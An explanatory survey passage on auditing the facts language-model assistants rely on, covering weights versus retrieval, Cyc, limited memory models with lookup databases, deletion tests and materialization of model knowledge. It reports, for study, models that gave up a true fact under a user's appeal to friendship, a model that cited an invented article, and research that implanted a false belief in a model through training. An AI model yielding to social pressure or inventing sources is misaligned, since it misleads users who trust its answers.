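# Auditing the facts that language-model assistants rely on

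## What it means for an assistant to rely on a fact

Assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that learned to predict how text continues by training on a very large amount of it. During training the network also acquires facts, such as capitals, boiling points and dates of birth. Nobody enters these facts one by one, and no file inside the network lists them. This makes an assistant hard to audit, where an audit means that an outsider can list a system's facts, trace their sources, test them and have errors corrected.

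Suppose that a user asks an assistant when Jane Doe, a living person, was born, and the assistant gives a wrong date. Such errors do happen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, while the true date is in autumn; and the privacy organisation noyb, in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), announced a legal complaint over another wrong birthday. An inspector who wants to deal with Jane Doe's date needs five things:

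1. a list of the facts that the system holds, in which to look for the date;
2. the source of each item and the history of its changes, together called its provenance;
3. a test of whether the item is true;
4. a way to correct the item without damaging others;
5. proof that the answer depended on the item.

An inspector who hasn't proved that the assistant relies on a database could correct a wrong date in it, and the assistant could still repeat the error because its answer came from somewhere else.

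Even listing the facts an assistant relies on is difficult. If an assistant returns the same wrong date every time, the inspector can record that date. DeepSeek-V3 returned three different dates, so it may have had no stored date, only a tendency to produce one. Kalai and colleagues explain why birthdays are prone to this problem. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to learn each one separately. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong before any further training.

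### Three places a fact can come from

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where an AI system's knowledge is stored. The first is the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or tools. The second is the context window, which is the text the model processes as it writes, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and a document the user has pasted in. The third is an external store, a database, set of documents or memory file outside the weights, which the model consults and people can read.

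A deployed assistant can draw on its weights, its context window and an external store in a single reply. The weights contain nothing about events after the training text ends, so many assistants can also search the web or look up notes on earlier conversations. If a user asks about Jane Doe, the software may run a search, copy passages from two web pages into the context window and have the model write an answer. The external store affects the reply only through that copied text, so a record that the search fails to return has no direct effect. The weights affect every step that the model carries out. They influence the search query, the choice between two people called Jane Doe, and which date the reply gives when a page conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that models settle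 such conflicts inconsistently.

Gao and colleagues call knowledge explicit when it is stored outside the agent that produced it, in a medium where others can read, cite and revise it directly. Knowledge is implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or in the numbers it computes while running. Knowledge stored outside the network is not always explicit. For example, engineers can update an external store of numerical vectors without retraining anything, but a person cannot read it. According to Gao and colleagues, people can inspect explicit knowledge, edit it, combine it, pass it on, verify it and attribute it to a source. Inspection, attribution, verification and editing correspond to the inspector's list, source, test and correction. The other two matter more for reuse than for an audit. None of the six properties proves that an answer depended on a fact, because a readable record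 may have played no part in the answer.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind that writes text from left to right. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

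Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. At the end of "Jane Doe's date of birth is", for instance, it can fetch what the network has already computed at "Jane Doe", or at a date in a web page further up. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. If x is the running vector at one token, a layer does this (leaving out some rescaling):

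x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

A feed-forward block consists of many units, or neurons, and each unit has two sets of weights. The unit compares the running vector with the first set, k, and produces a number n that depends on how well they match. It then adds n times the second set, v, to the stream. Over all units the block computes

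feedforward(x) = n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …, with nᵢ = g(x · kᵢ),

where g is a simple non-linear function. One influential reading, which Ferrando and colleagues take from work by Geva and others in 2021, treats this as a memory. The k weights are keys that detect a pattern in the text, such as a person's name, and the v weights are values that push the output towards particular words.

Keys and values are weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The running vectors and the numbers n are activations, which the network computes afresh for each text. A birthday that comes from the weights is therefore not written anywhere as a date until activations produce it, while a birthday from a web page arrives through attention. Both are added to the same vector, and because the final scores depend on that sum in a simple way, a researcher can calculate how much each block contributed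 to the date. But the calculation gives only one figure per block, and each block is used for many facts.

### Two facts in the same weights

An inspector who audits facts one at a time needs a unit to count. This is usually the fact triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, discovered, radium). W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, a standard for data on the web, builds graphs of information from such triples and uses the term "predicate" for the relation. A bare triple doesn't record where it came from or when it holds. Gao and colleagues therefore attach to each unit of knowledge the conditions under which it applies, its provenance, and its status, including whether someone observed it or only inferred it.

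A neural network can learn triples without storing them as separate items. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on triples of the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), taken from two family trees of twelve people each. The network received the first two terms and had to supply the third. No triple had its own unit. In one of Hinton's examples, a unit becomes active whenever person 1 is old and the relationship is between people of the same age, which makes the network more likely to answer with an old person. Such a unit helps the network complete many triples without storing any single one.

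This is a distributed representation, a coding in which each item takes up many units and each unit takes part in many items. Two weights are enough to see the effect. Imagine a network with two input units and one output, which gives a month of birth as a number. Anna's pattern on the input units is (1, 1) and Ben's is (1, −1). Training has taught the network that Anna's month is March (3) and Ben's is July (7). The output is w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second, so

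w₁ + w₂ = 3 for Anna,

w₁ − w₂ = 7 for Ben.

The only solution is w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −2. Neither weight is either person's month of birth, and the month computed for each person depends on both weights.

Now suppose that Anna was really born in April. Raising both weights by a half, to 5.5 and −1.5, gives 4 for Anna and still 7 for Ben. Changing only one weight could also correct Anna's month, but it would change Ben's. Raising w₁ to 6 would move his to August, and raising w₂ to −1 would move it to June. The change to both weights is a step along Anna's pattern, and it leaves Ben's month unchanged because the two patterns are orthogonal, meaning that their term-by-term products add up to zero. If the patterns were more alike, the same kind of step would shift Ben's month as well.

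If engineers made all patterns orthogonal, a network would lose useful generalisation between similar things, as Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) point out in *Distributed Representations*. When a network that has similar patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas learns that chimpanzees like onions, it also raises its estimate that gorillas do. With birthdays, the same spillover is pure interference, since Anna's birth month is no evidence about Ben's.

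The small network also gives answers for people who were not in its training data. For someone with the pattern (1, 0), it outputs 5, for May, and nothing in the output shows that this answer is made up. Hinton and colleagues concluded that distributed memory in general has no sharp boundary between recall and plausible reconstruction. They still expected networks to use separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed coding inside each module. Large networks may also represent more features in a layer than the layer has units, which researchers call superposition.

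### Commitment, reliance and belief

An inspector can observe what an assistant writes and does, but cannot read triples off its weights. A factual commitment is a statement about the world that an assistant asserts, or acts on as if it were true. The term is borrowed from linguistics, where *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes assertion as "publicly committing to the truth of a proposition". An assistant can also act on a commitment without stating it. If it enters Jane Doe's age on a form, it relies on a date of birth that it does not mention. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested for unstated commitments in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They trained a model on the false claim that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, gave it tasks such as writing the code for a smart oven, and had a second model judge whether the results fitted the false claim.

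An answer relies on a fact if changing that fact, and nothing else, would change the answer. An inspector can use this test to find out where a date came from, which the assistant's commitment to the date does not show. Suppose a web page returned by the search gave the wrong date for Jane Doe. The inspector changes the date in the passage copied from that page, leaves everything else the same, and asks the question again many times. One run is not enough because the software draws tokens at random, so the answer could change by chance. If the wrong date becomes less likely over many runs, the answer relied on the page.

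Sometimes the page and the weights point to the same wrong date, so changing only one of them may leave the answer the same. In that case, by the definition, the answer relies on the two together but on neither alone, and an inspector who tests them one at a time will miss this. The condition "with all else held fixed" is also easy to meet for a sentence on a page but not for a fact in the weights, as Anna and Ben show.

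Related work often uses interventions as tests. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, compare a system's success when a mechanism is switched on and when it is switched off. They also insist on separating the parts of the system from the auditor's instruments. A readout that the auditor supplies counts as an instrument, and findings that depend on it hold only under the auditor's interpretation. Likewise, a list of facts that an inspector extracts from a model is a measurement, and only an intervention can show that the model's answers depend on what the list records.

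Whether an assistant that relies on a fact also believes it depends on what counts as belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the interpretationist view, on which a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the position of other philosophers, who also require an internal structure that reflects the proposition. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network too, and set four requirements for a belief-like state: it should be accurate where the model can be expected to have the right answer, coherent when a sentence is negated or rephrased, uniform across subjects, and in use, so that tampering with it changes the output. Slocum and colleagues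 use a similar engineering standard called belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary training in related tasks, under challenge and in the model's activations.

Capable models partly meet the behavioural standard. Smolin and Wilder put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to each model on 500 cases in each of three domains, including kidney disease screening. From some of the responses they inferred a single number, the degree of belief, and used it to predict others. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of correct ranking where chance is 0.5. But in two models examined more closely, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which some models accepted that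 Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship and trust, although newer models resisted longer. So it is often unclear whether a belief would belong to the model or to one conversation with it. "Commitment" is the safer word for an audit, because an inspector can establish what an assistant asserted or acted on in a given conversation without settling that question.

### Five views on opening the facts to inspection

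Researchers disagree about where an audit should start. Some want to keep the facts in an external store, where people can read and change them, and use the network mainly for language and reasoning. Others want to question the model systematically and store its answers as a database of fact triples, a process called materialization. Supporters of locate-and-edit methods want to find the weights that hold a fact and change them to store a different one. A fourth group tries to translate the network's activations into readable sentences. A fifth checks only the model's answers and the sources behind them.

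## The view that facts should be kept outside the network

If an assistant kept its facts in an external store, listing, tracing and correcting them would be ordinary database work. Researchers were building systems like this long before language models could hold a conversation. One of them shows what an inspector could gain and how much labour such a system takes.

### Facts and rules written by hand

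That system is Cyc, which about 50 people at the company Cycorp had worked on for four decades by 2023. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, contrast it with language models, whose outputs they call "plausible, but not necessarily correct". In one of their examples, a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer, and it cited an invented article with a real journal and real authors. They argue that a trustworthy system should be able to answer one "why?" after another until it reaches statements that it takes as given, and that every statement on the way should have a known source. They admit that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but say that science and serious medical or financial decisions require it.

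Cycorp's staff write each statement in a logical language and check it by hand before they enter it. The rule that people love their children becomes

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

or, in words, whenever a person x has a child y, x loves y. An inference engine, a program that derives new statements from old ones, can apply such rules mechanically. Lenat and Marcus describe a scene in which someone sees their daughter take her first step, and ask whether that person is smiling. The engine starts from the assumption that the person is not smiling. It combines this with the scene and with rules such as "a daughter is a child", "a first step is a significant accomplishment" and "people smile when something makes them happy". One combination yields that people love their daughters, and another that this person loves this daughter. About half a dozen steps later the engine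 reaches a contradiction, so the assumption must be false.

The chain of steps also explains the answer. Cyc records which facts and rules each step used and where they came from, so an inspector who doubts the answer can look for a faulty premise. The premises hold only by default, since not every parent smiles, so the chain is a strong argument but not a proof.

Almost all of Cyc's tens of millions of entries are general rules. Cyc looks up most particular facts on the internet or in databases that Cycorp has matched to Cyc's vocabulary. Jane Doe's date of birth, for example, would be stored in a connected database, and Cyc would supply the rule for calculating her age.

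Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that "the inference engine runs much too slowly" if a logic can express anything people say in English. Most builders of logical systems therefore use knowledge graphs, which are networks of fact triples that programs can search quickly. These builders accept that simple triples can't capture the nesting in common statements like "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to…".

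Cycorp kept the expressive language and made reasoning faster by letting Cyc store an assertion in several redundant formats, each with a specialised reasoner that works fast on the problems it fits. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general engine might have to follow dozens of links, each from a place to a larger place that contains it. One of Cyc's reasoners computes all such chains in advance, so it can answer in a single step. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. A general theorem prover was the last resort until Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on over a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. Cyc's speed therefore depends on people building a new reasoner whenever Cyc is too slow on a new kind of problem.

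The knowledge took about 2,000 person-years to write, and Cycorp found that larger teams generally got less done. Lenat and Marcus conclude that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine the formal approach with language models.

### Documents as the store

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) avoids the need to enter facts by hand. The store is a collection of existing documents, such as Wikipedia or a company's files. A program cuts them into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, the program ranks the passages by how well they match it, using either shared words or the similarity of vectors that represent meaning. It then copies the best few into the context window. An inspector can read the passage that gave Jane Doe's wrong date, see which page it came from and correct that page without changing the network.

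The old date can still come from the model's weights if the search finds nothing about Jane Doe or if the model relies on what it learned in training instead of the corrected page. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) see this as the main difference between retrieval and their own approach in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They want a model whose knowledge is "fully modular and controllable", so they try to keep the network from learning specific facts.

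### A model that learns to look facts up

They call the result a limited memory language model. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), called it a large memory language model and used a sentence about Napoleon's birth to explain which knowledge goes where. The general knowledge that a person has a mother and a date of birth applies in many contexts and can stay in the weights, while Napoleon's actual date of birth is useful in very few contexts and belongs in the store.

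The training text is about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked up 1,000 documents by inserting a lookup wherever a specific fact was about to appear. Each lookup consists of an entity, a relation and a value. Because GPT-4o had the whole passage as input, some of its lookups relied on later text that a model writing from left to right would not yet have. To remove these, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a filter model on the marked-up text and discarded the 10 percent of lookups that it predicted worst. They then trained an annotator model on the cleaned examples and used it to mark up the whole training text. The resulting lookups form a database of 54.6 million triples.

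A marked-up sentence about Jane Doe would look like this:

Jane Doe was born on [Jane Doe, Birth Date → 3 May 1980] 3 May 1980.

Normally a model learns by adjusting its weights to make every token of the training text more probable, given the tokens before it. Zhao and colleagues leave some tokens out of the sum that training minimises, which is called the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens),

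where mₜ is 0 if the token xₜ belongs to a looked-up value or is the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 otherwise. The date inside the brackets therefore has no effect on the weights. The date after the brackets does count, but by then it is already in the context window and the model only has to copy it. Treat the date as a single token for simplicity. A model that gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000 without a lookup would incur a loss of 6.9, which training would reduce by storing the date in the weights. A model that copies it with a probability of 0.99 incurs a loss of 0.01, so training has almost nothing left to gain from memorising it. What the model does learn is when to start a lookup, what to ask for and how to use the result.

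When the finished model writes "Jane Doe was born on", it produces the marker that starts a lookup, followed by the query "Jane Doe, Birth Date". The software turns the query into a vector a and compares it with the vector b of each stored entry by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It returns the value of the closest entry if the similarity is at least 0.6, and the word "unknown" otherwise. The model then continues from there. This fuzzy matching allows for differences in wording, such as "Date of Birth" in place of "Birth Date". When Zhao and colleagues instead forced the model to choose among the exact entries in the database, it wrote less accurate biographies.

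### What the lookups achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same text, one with lookups and one without. They tested the models on FActScore, the share of claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports; T-REx, in which the model completes a factual sentence; and PopQA questions about little-known people and things. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | FActScore | T-REx, exact match | PopQA |
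|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited memory model, 382 million parameters | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same limited memory model, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the small model nearly matched Llama 2 7B, a Meta model about 18 times its size, on biographies, and did far better on little-known subjects. Asked for a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, Llama 2 called him the author of *The Artist's Way* and listed reader ratings for the book. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small model had trained only on Wikipedia, which is full of biographies. The standard model of the same size is a better comparison, and the small model with its database scored 17.9 points higher.

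The gain on T-REx was smaller and depended on the scoring. Exact match accepts the right word anywhere among the first five that the model writes. The 2025 version also reports how often the first token was right. On that measure, the 382-million-parameter model rose only from 34.5 to 34.6 percent, while three smaller models gained between 4 and 5 points.

Lookups also made the models better at predicting Wikipedia articles outside their training data, even when some lookups failed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "learning to lookup specific facts is easier than memorizing them".

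Their comparison with document retrieval gave a mixed result. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, four retrieved Wikipedia passages for each prompt. A limited memory model of the same size scored higher on FActScore (23.9 against 20.1) and PopQA (52.0 against 37.5), but much lower on T-REx (58.7 against 75.8). T-REx sentences come from Wikipedia, so retrieval can often find the exact sentence the model has to complete. GPT-2 had also trained on different text, so it is hard to tell how much of each gap is due to the method.

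Deletion was the test closest to an audit. TOFU is a benchmark of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Zhao and colleagues put the authors' details in a database, trained a model to look them up, and then deleted the entries for 5 percent of the material. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen those authors. In a statistical test, it did not differ significantly from a model trained only on the rest, and its other answers did not get worse. A model whose weights were instead retrained to suppress the unwanted answers lost some general ability.

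This is good evidence that deletion can work under tidy conditions, but failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Zhao and colleagues also ran this test on an existing Llama model to which they had added lookups, and assumed that the database represented the invented facts completely. A database extracted from ordinary text is less orderly, as Jane Doe's case illustrates.

### Correcting a date of birth in the database

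Suppose that Jane Doe was born on 5 March 1980, and that the annotator took the wrong date, 3 May, from a careless article. To correct it, an inspector would take these steps:

1. Search the database for Jane Doe under every form of her name. This turns up (Jane Doe, Birth Date) and (Jane A. Doe, Date of Birth), both with the value 3 May 1980.
2. Check the date against a reliable document and change both values to 5 March 1980.
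3. Ask the assistant for the date in several different wordings, and read in its output which query it wrote and which value came back.
4. Ask for a few other people's dates to make sure that they are unchanged.

This edit changes no weights, so it can't shift another person's birth month the way correcting Anna's could shift Ben's. The inspector also doesn't need to know how the network works.

Finding all the entries is difficult. The database has 8.5 million names for relations, one for every six or seven triples, so the same fact can easily appear under several names. If the inspector misses the entry for Jane A. Doe, a question that uses her middle initial may still bring back the old date. An entry that gives her star sign as Taurus will also stay wrong, because nothing in a plain list of triples connects it to her birthday. Cyc could use a rule to derive the sign from the date.

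Deleting the date could also lead the assistant to give a wrong one. Suppose Jane Doe asks for her birthday to be removed, and the database also contains her sister Joan's. The query about Jane might match Joan's entry with a similarity of 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the assistant would present Joan's birthday as Jane's.

The triples also have no field for a source, so the inspector can trace the error to the article that introduced it only if someone recorded that link separately.

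### Keeping the store up to date

Even a correct store goes out of date. If Jane Doe changes jobs, a new article will name her new employer, but the old article stays in the collection and a search may return it. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ERASE, a method that revises the store whenever a document arrives.

In the 2024 version of the paper, ERASE retrieves the stored facts whose vectors are most similar to a new document's, and a language model updates them. ERASE also extracts facts from the document and adds them to the store. Li and colleagues tested this with questions about a stream of news articles and about conversations. Compared with ordinary retrieval, ERASE raised accuracy by 7 to 13 percentage points with Mixtral-8x7B and by 6 to 10 points with Llama-3-8B.

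ERASE assumes that the facts that need revision are the ones most similar to the new document. That will often be true of Jane Doe's job title, but it is less likely to be true of an entry listing the staff of her old department, which her move also makes wrong. ERASE also uses a language model to edit the entries, and the model can make mistakes. An inspector would therefore need the earlier wording of each entry and the document that led to the change.

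### Models that may assert only what the store contains

Correcting the store doesn't stop an assistant from saying things that aren't in it. To prevent this, *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (Zappa, 2026) proposes a "Large Knowledge Model", which would produce references to claims in a store, whereas ordinary language models produce tokens. A separate language layer would turn the claims into prose. This layer could use only claims admitted to the store, and it would have to refuse openly when the store didn't cover a question.

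The proposal builds on the Semantic Web, a long-running effort to publish data that software can interpret. Its main tools are triples and ontologies. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. Like Gao and colleagues, Zappa wants each claim to include its conditions, source, status and kind of evidence. Without this information, software can't recognise a contradiction. For example, two databases may report different sugar chains at the same position on a protein. The reports contradict each other if they describe the same tissue, but both may be right if the tissues differ, and the triples alone don't show which is the case. Jane Doe's old date could stay on file with a status such as "superseded", so that an inspector could see that it was once in use and what replaced it.

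Refusing correctly is difficult because Semantic Web data follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false. If a store lacks Jane Doe's birthday, the assistant cannot tell whether the store should have contained it. Zappa proposes that the people who maintain a store declare what it covers, such as the birthdays of everyone who was a member of a parliament on a certain date. The assistant could then answer a question about a member and decline one about a private citizen, naming the kind of information it lacks.

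Most of this is still a plan. Zappa describes the coverage declarations as not yet built and the expected benefits as hypotheses to test. The proposal also leaves the quality of the store to its maintainers, since a reference shows only that a claim is in the store, and the store can contain errors such as a false birthday.

### Objections and replies

Limited memory models exist, but so far they are very small. Zhao and colleagues' largest has 382 million parameters. On five tests of language understanding, it averaged 37.8 percent and its standard counterpart averaged 37.7, while guessing would score 30.7. We can't tell from models that score so close to chance whether keeping facts outside the network would damage a larger model's abilities.

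Members of the same group have since trained a stronger model, with 360 million parameters, on 90 billion tokens of web text (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *CO-LMLM*). It averaged 55.1 percent on the same five tests, against 55.0 for a standard model trained on that text. This is better evidence that lookups don't harm general performance. Its database contains short pieces of text instead of triples, so it can hold facts that don't fit the pattern of subject, relation and object. Each entry links to the document it came from, which supplies the missing source field.

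With a database drawn from Wikipedia, the model answered 21.7 percent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The standard model of the same size answered 1.3 percent. The model with the database did about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, both much larger commercial models from earlier years. But those models were answering from their weights, so the result is better evidence of the value of a database than of the small network's ability. Feldman and colleagues also built a database of 2.2 billion entries, which improved the model's predictions of web text. They leave larger models and adaptation to practical uses for later work.

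Their comparison with document retrieval is fairer than the earlier one because both models trained on the same web text. The lookup model did better on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified, while the standard model with retrieved passages did better on T-REx and TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions. A lookup model that also received the passages beat both on all four tests, though only narrowly on T-REx.

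The new design makes the query harder to inspect. Zhao and colleagues' model writes its query in words, while Feldman and colleagues' model uses its running vector at the start of the lookup. That vector carries more of the context, but nobody can read it. An inspector can see what came back from the database but has to guess what the query was meant to retrieve.

Wrong lookups are a more immediate problem than scale. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the model's answers to PopQA questions and found 45 errors. The lookup returned the wrong text in 32 of them, the model never looked up the relevant fact in 12, and it had the right text but failed to use it in only one. Asked who wrote *Rage*, it found Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's. Across the whole PopQA test, forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 answers and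 made 63 right answers wrong.

Zhao and colleagues concede that noise in the database and fuzzy matching both introduce errors, but say these errors are easy to trace. This is a real advantage in an audit, because if the assistant gives the birthday of a different Jane Doe, the inspector can find the entry it used. But the user still gets the wrong date and may have no reason to check it.

Fuzzy matching can also bring back deleted facts. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) independently tested the public 382-million-parameter model. They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact and its known aliases deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. After deletion from the original database, the model still gave the deleted answer 0.7 percent of the time. In small databases that they had filled with related entries,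 the figure rose to 13.6 percent. When they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, for instance, the model used another entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government.

Even with the database intact, the model answered only about a third to a half of the questions correctly, so a rate of 13.6 percent is a large share of what it could answer. However, the software in this test returned the closest entry even when its similarity was below the 0.6 threshold. A system that enforced the threshold might have recovered fewer deleted facts. Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting all entries within a certain similarity of the target, or storing each fact once and having its aliases point to that record.

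The last objection is that facts may leak into the weights despite the masking. The annotator misses some facts, which then stay in the training text. Feldman and colleagues found that their annotators missed only 19 of 723 facts in a sample, but some of the generated questions gave away facts from later in the document. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the network.

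In the most reassuring result, from Raeesi and Roed, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11 percent of 12,228 tests with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. This may understate what the weights contain, because in that condition a lookup returns "unknown", and the model has been trained to repeat whatever a lookup returns. Zhao and colleagues' own model still completed 38.5 percent of T-REx sentences with its database off. Some of those answers must be easy guesses from the rest of the sentence, such as a nationality inferred from a name, but neither test distinguishes guesses from facts stored in the weights.

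An assistant can also be designed to rely on its weights when a lookup fails. When Feldman and colleagues' model finds no close match, it continues writing so that it can still answer questions the database doesn't cover. An inspector can see which statements came without a successful lookup and treat them with more suspicion. But these statements have no database entry to correct, so if Jane Doe's wrong date is in one of them, the inspector again has to deal with a fact stored in the weights.

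## The view that a model's facts can be listed by questioning it

An inspector who can't read a fact off a model's weights can still ask the model about it. Materialization uses such questions to list as many facts as the model can output. It only requires sending the model questions, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose weights are secret.

### Filling in the blanks

The idea goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues asked whether a language model could stand in for a knowledge base, a database of facts. They tested models such as BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words. For each relation, they wrote one sentence with two gaps, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". They then filled in the subject and had the model rank about 21,000 tokens as candidates for the object. They counted a model as knowing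 a fact if it filled the gap correctly.

The largest BERT model ranked the right token first for 32.3 percent of the facts in T-REx. It did best on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, where it scored 74.5 percent. In another collection it got 16.1 percent of birthplaces right but only 1.4 percent of birth dates, less than the 1.9 percent a program would have scored by always giving the most common date.

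A database made from a model's top answers can also leave out alternatives that were almost as probable. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first, but it gave Rome and the correct answer, Florence, almost the same probability, about 17 percent each. Naples had 15 percent.

Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound on the factual knowledge in the models, because a different sentence might have produced the right answer. They compared this to querying an ordinary database, where a search for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the relation is named "works-for".

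Wording mattered a great deal. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, collected 328 wordings for 38 relations. A consistent model should name the same television network after "Homeland premiered on" as after "Homeland originally aired on". The large BERT model gave the same answer to 61.1 percent of such pairs. It was right in 48.1 percent of cases with the original wording, in 65.7 percent with at least one wording and in 29.5 percent with every wording. Estimates of how much BERT knows therefore depend on whether a correct answer to one wording counts as knowledge. The test also raised these figures by letting the model choose only among objects that fitted the relation.

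Newer models still have this problem. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that rewording questions usually changed a model's overall accuracy only modestly, but individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23 percent in the worst cases. Models often got a question right in at least one wording, so Faghih and colleagues suggest that models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently.

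A model can also give a right answer without having stored the fact. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a 2021 review, describes experiments in which BERT guessed answers from superficial cues and its accuracy fell steeply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023), Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues tested later models on mostly obscure subjects from Wikidata, a public, volunteer-maintained database. On average across types of fact, 49 percent of GPT-4's answers were right. For people's native languages, 85 percent were right, probably because a person's name often suggests the language.

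### Letting the answers supply the next question

These tests can't reveal a fact that nobody thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this limitation availability bias. In their method, GPTKB, the model's own answers determine what to ask next:

1. Choose a first entity, called the seed. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, an engineer who anticipated hyperlinks in 1945.
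2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about the entity, as triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and requests an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
3. Have the model pick out the named entities among the objects of these triples. MIT, where Bush worked, is a named entity, while his date of birth is not.
4. Put the new entities in a queue, take the next one and return to step 2.
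5. When the queue is empty or the budget runs out, merge the duplicates.

The program works through the queue in layers, starting with everything one step away from Bush. It reaches MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. It would reach Jane Doe only if an answer about something else mentioned her, so an inspector interested in her should use her name as the seed.

Merging is necessary because the model may call the same relation "instanceOf" in one answer and "isA" in another. The program compares each relation r with all more frequent ones and merges it into the most similar if their similarity exceeds

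threshold(r) = 1.4 × log f(r) / log f(most frequent relation),

where f is the number of triples that use a relation. The threshold can't go below 0.75 or above 0.95. If the most frequent relation occurs 3 million times, a relation that occurs 10,000 times needs a similarity of 0.86, while one that occurs 100 times needs only 0.75. Rare names therefore disappear more easily, sometimes wrongly. In a later version of the list, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that the program had merged "founder" with "founder of", which reverses the meaning.

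To save time, the program compares two entries for people only if they have the same date of birth. It merges them if the names are similar enough and 30 percent of the triples are identical. If Jane Doe and Jane A. Doe are the same person but the model gives them different birth dates, the program never compares the two entries, so a wrong date leaves her on the list twice.

With OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, the process took 27 hours and cost $3,500. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten layers. By then they had asked about 5.8 million names and received 101 million triples for 2.9 million of them. Some entities were made up, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

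*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents the next version, which took 18 days and cost $14,136 to build. It contains 100 million triples from the stronger model GPT-4.1. The project's website compares five models' answers about 100 selected entities. For the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a GPT model and a Llama model both gave a date of birth that disagrees with Wikipedia.

### Telling the city of Munich from the film

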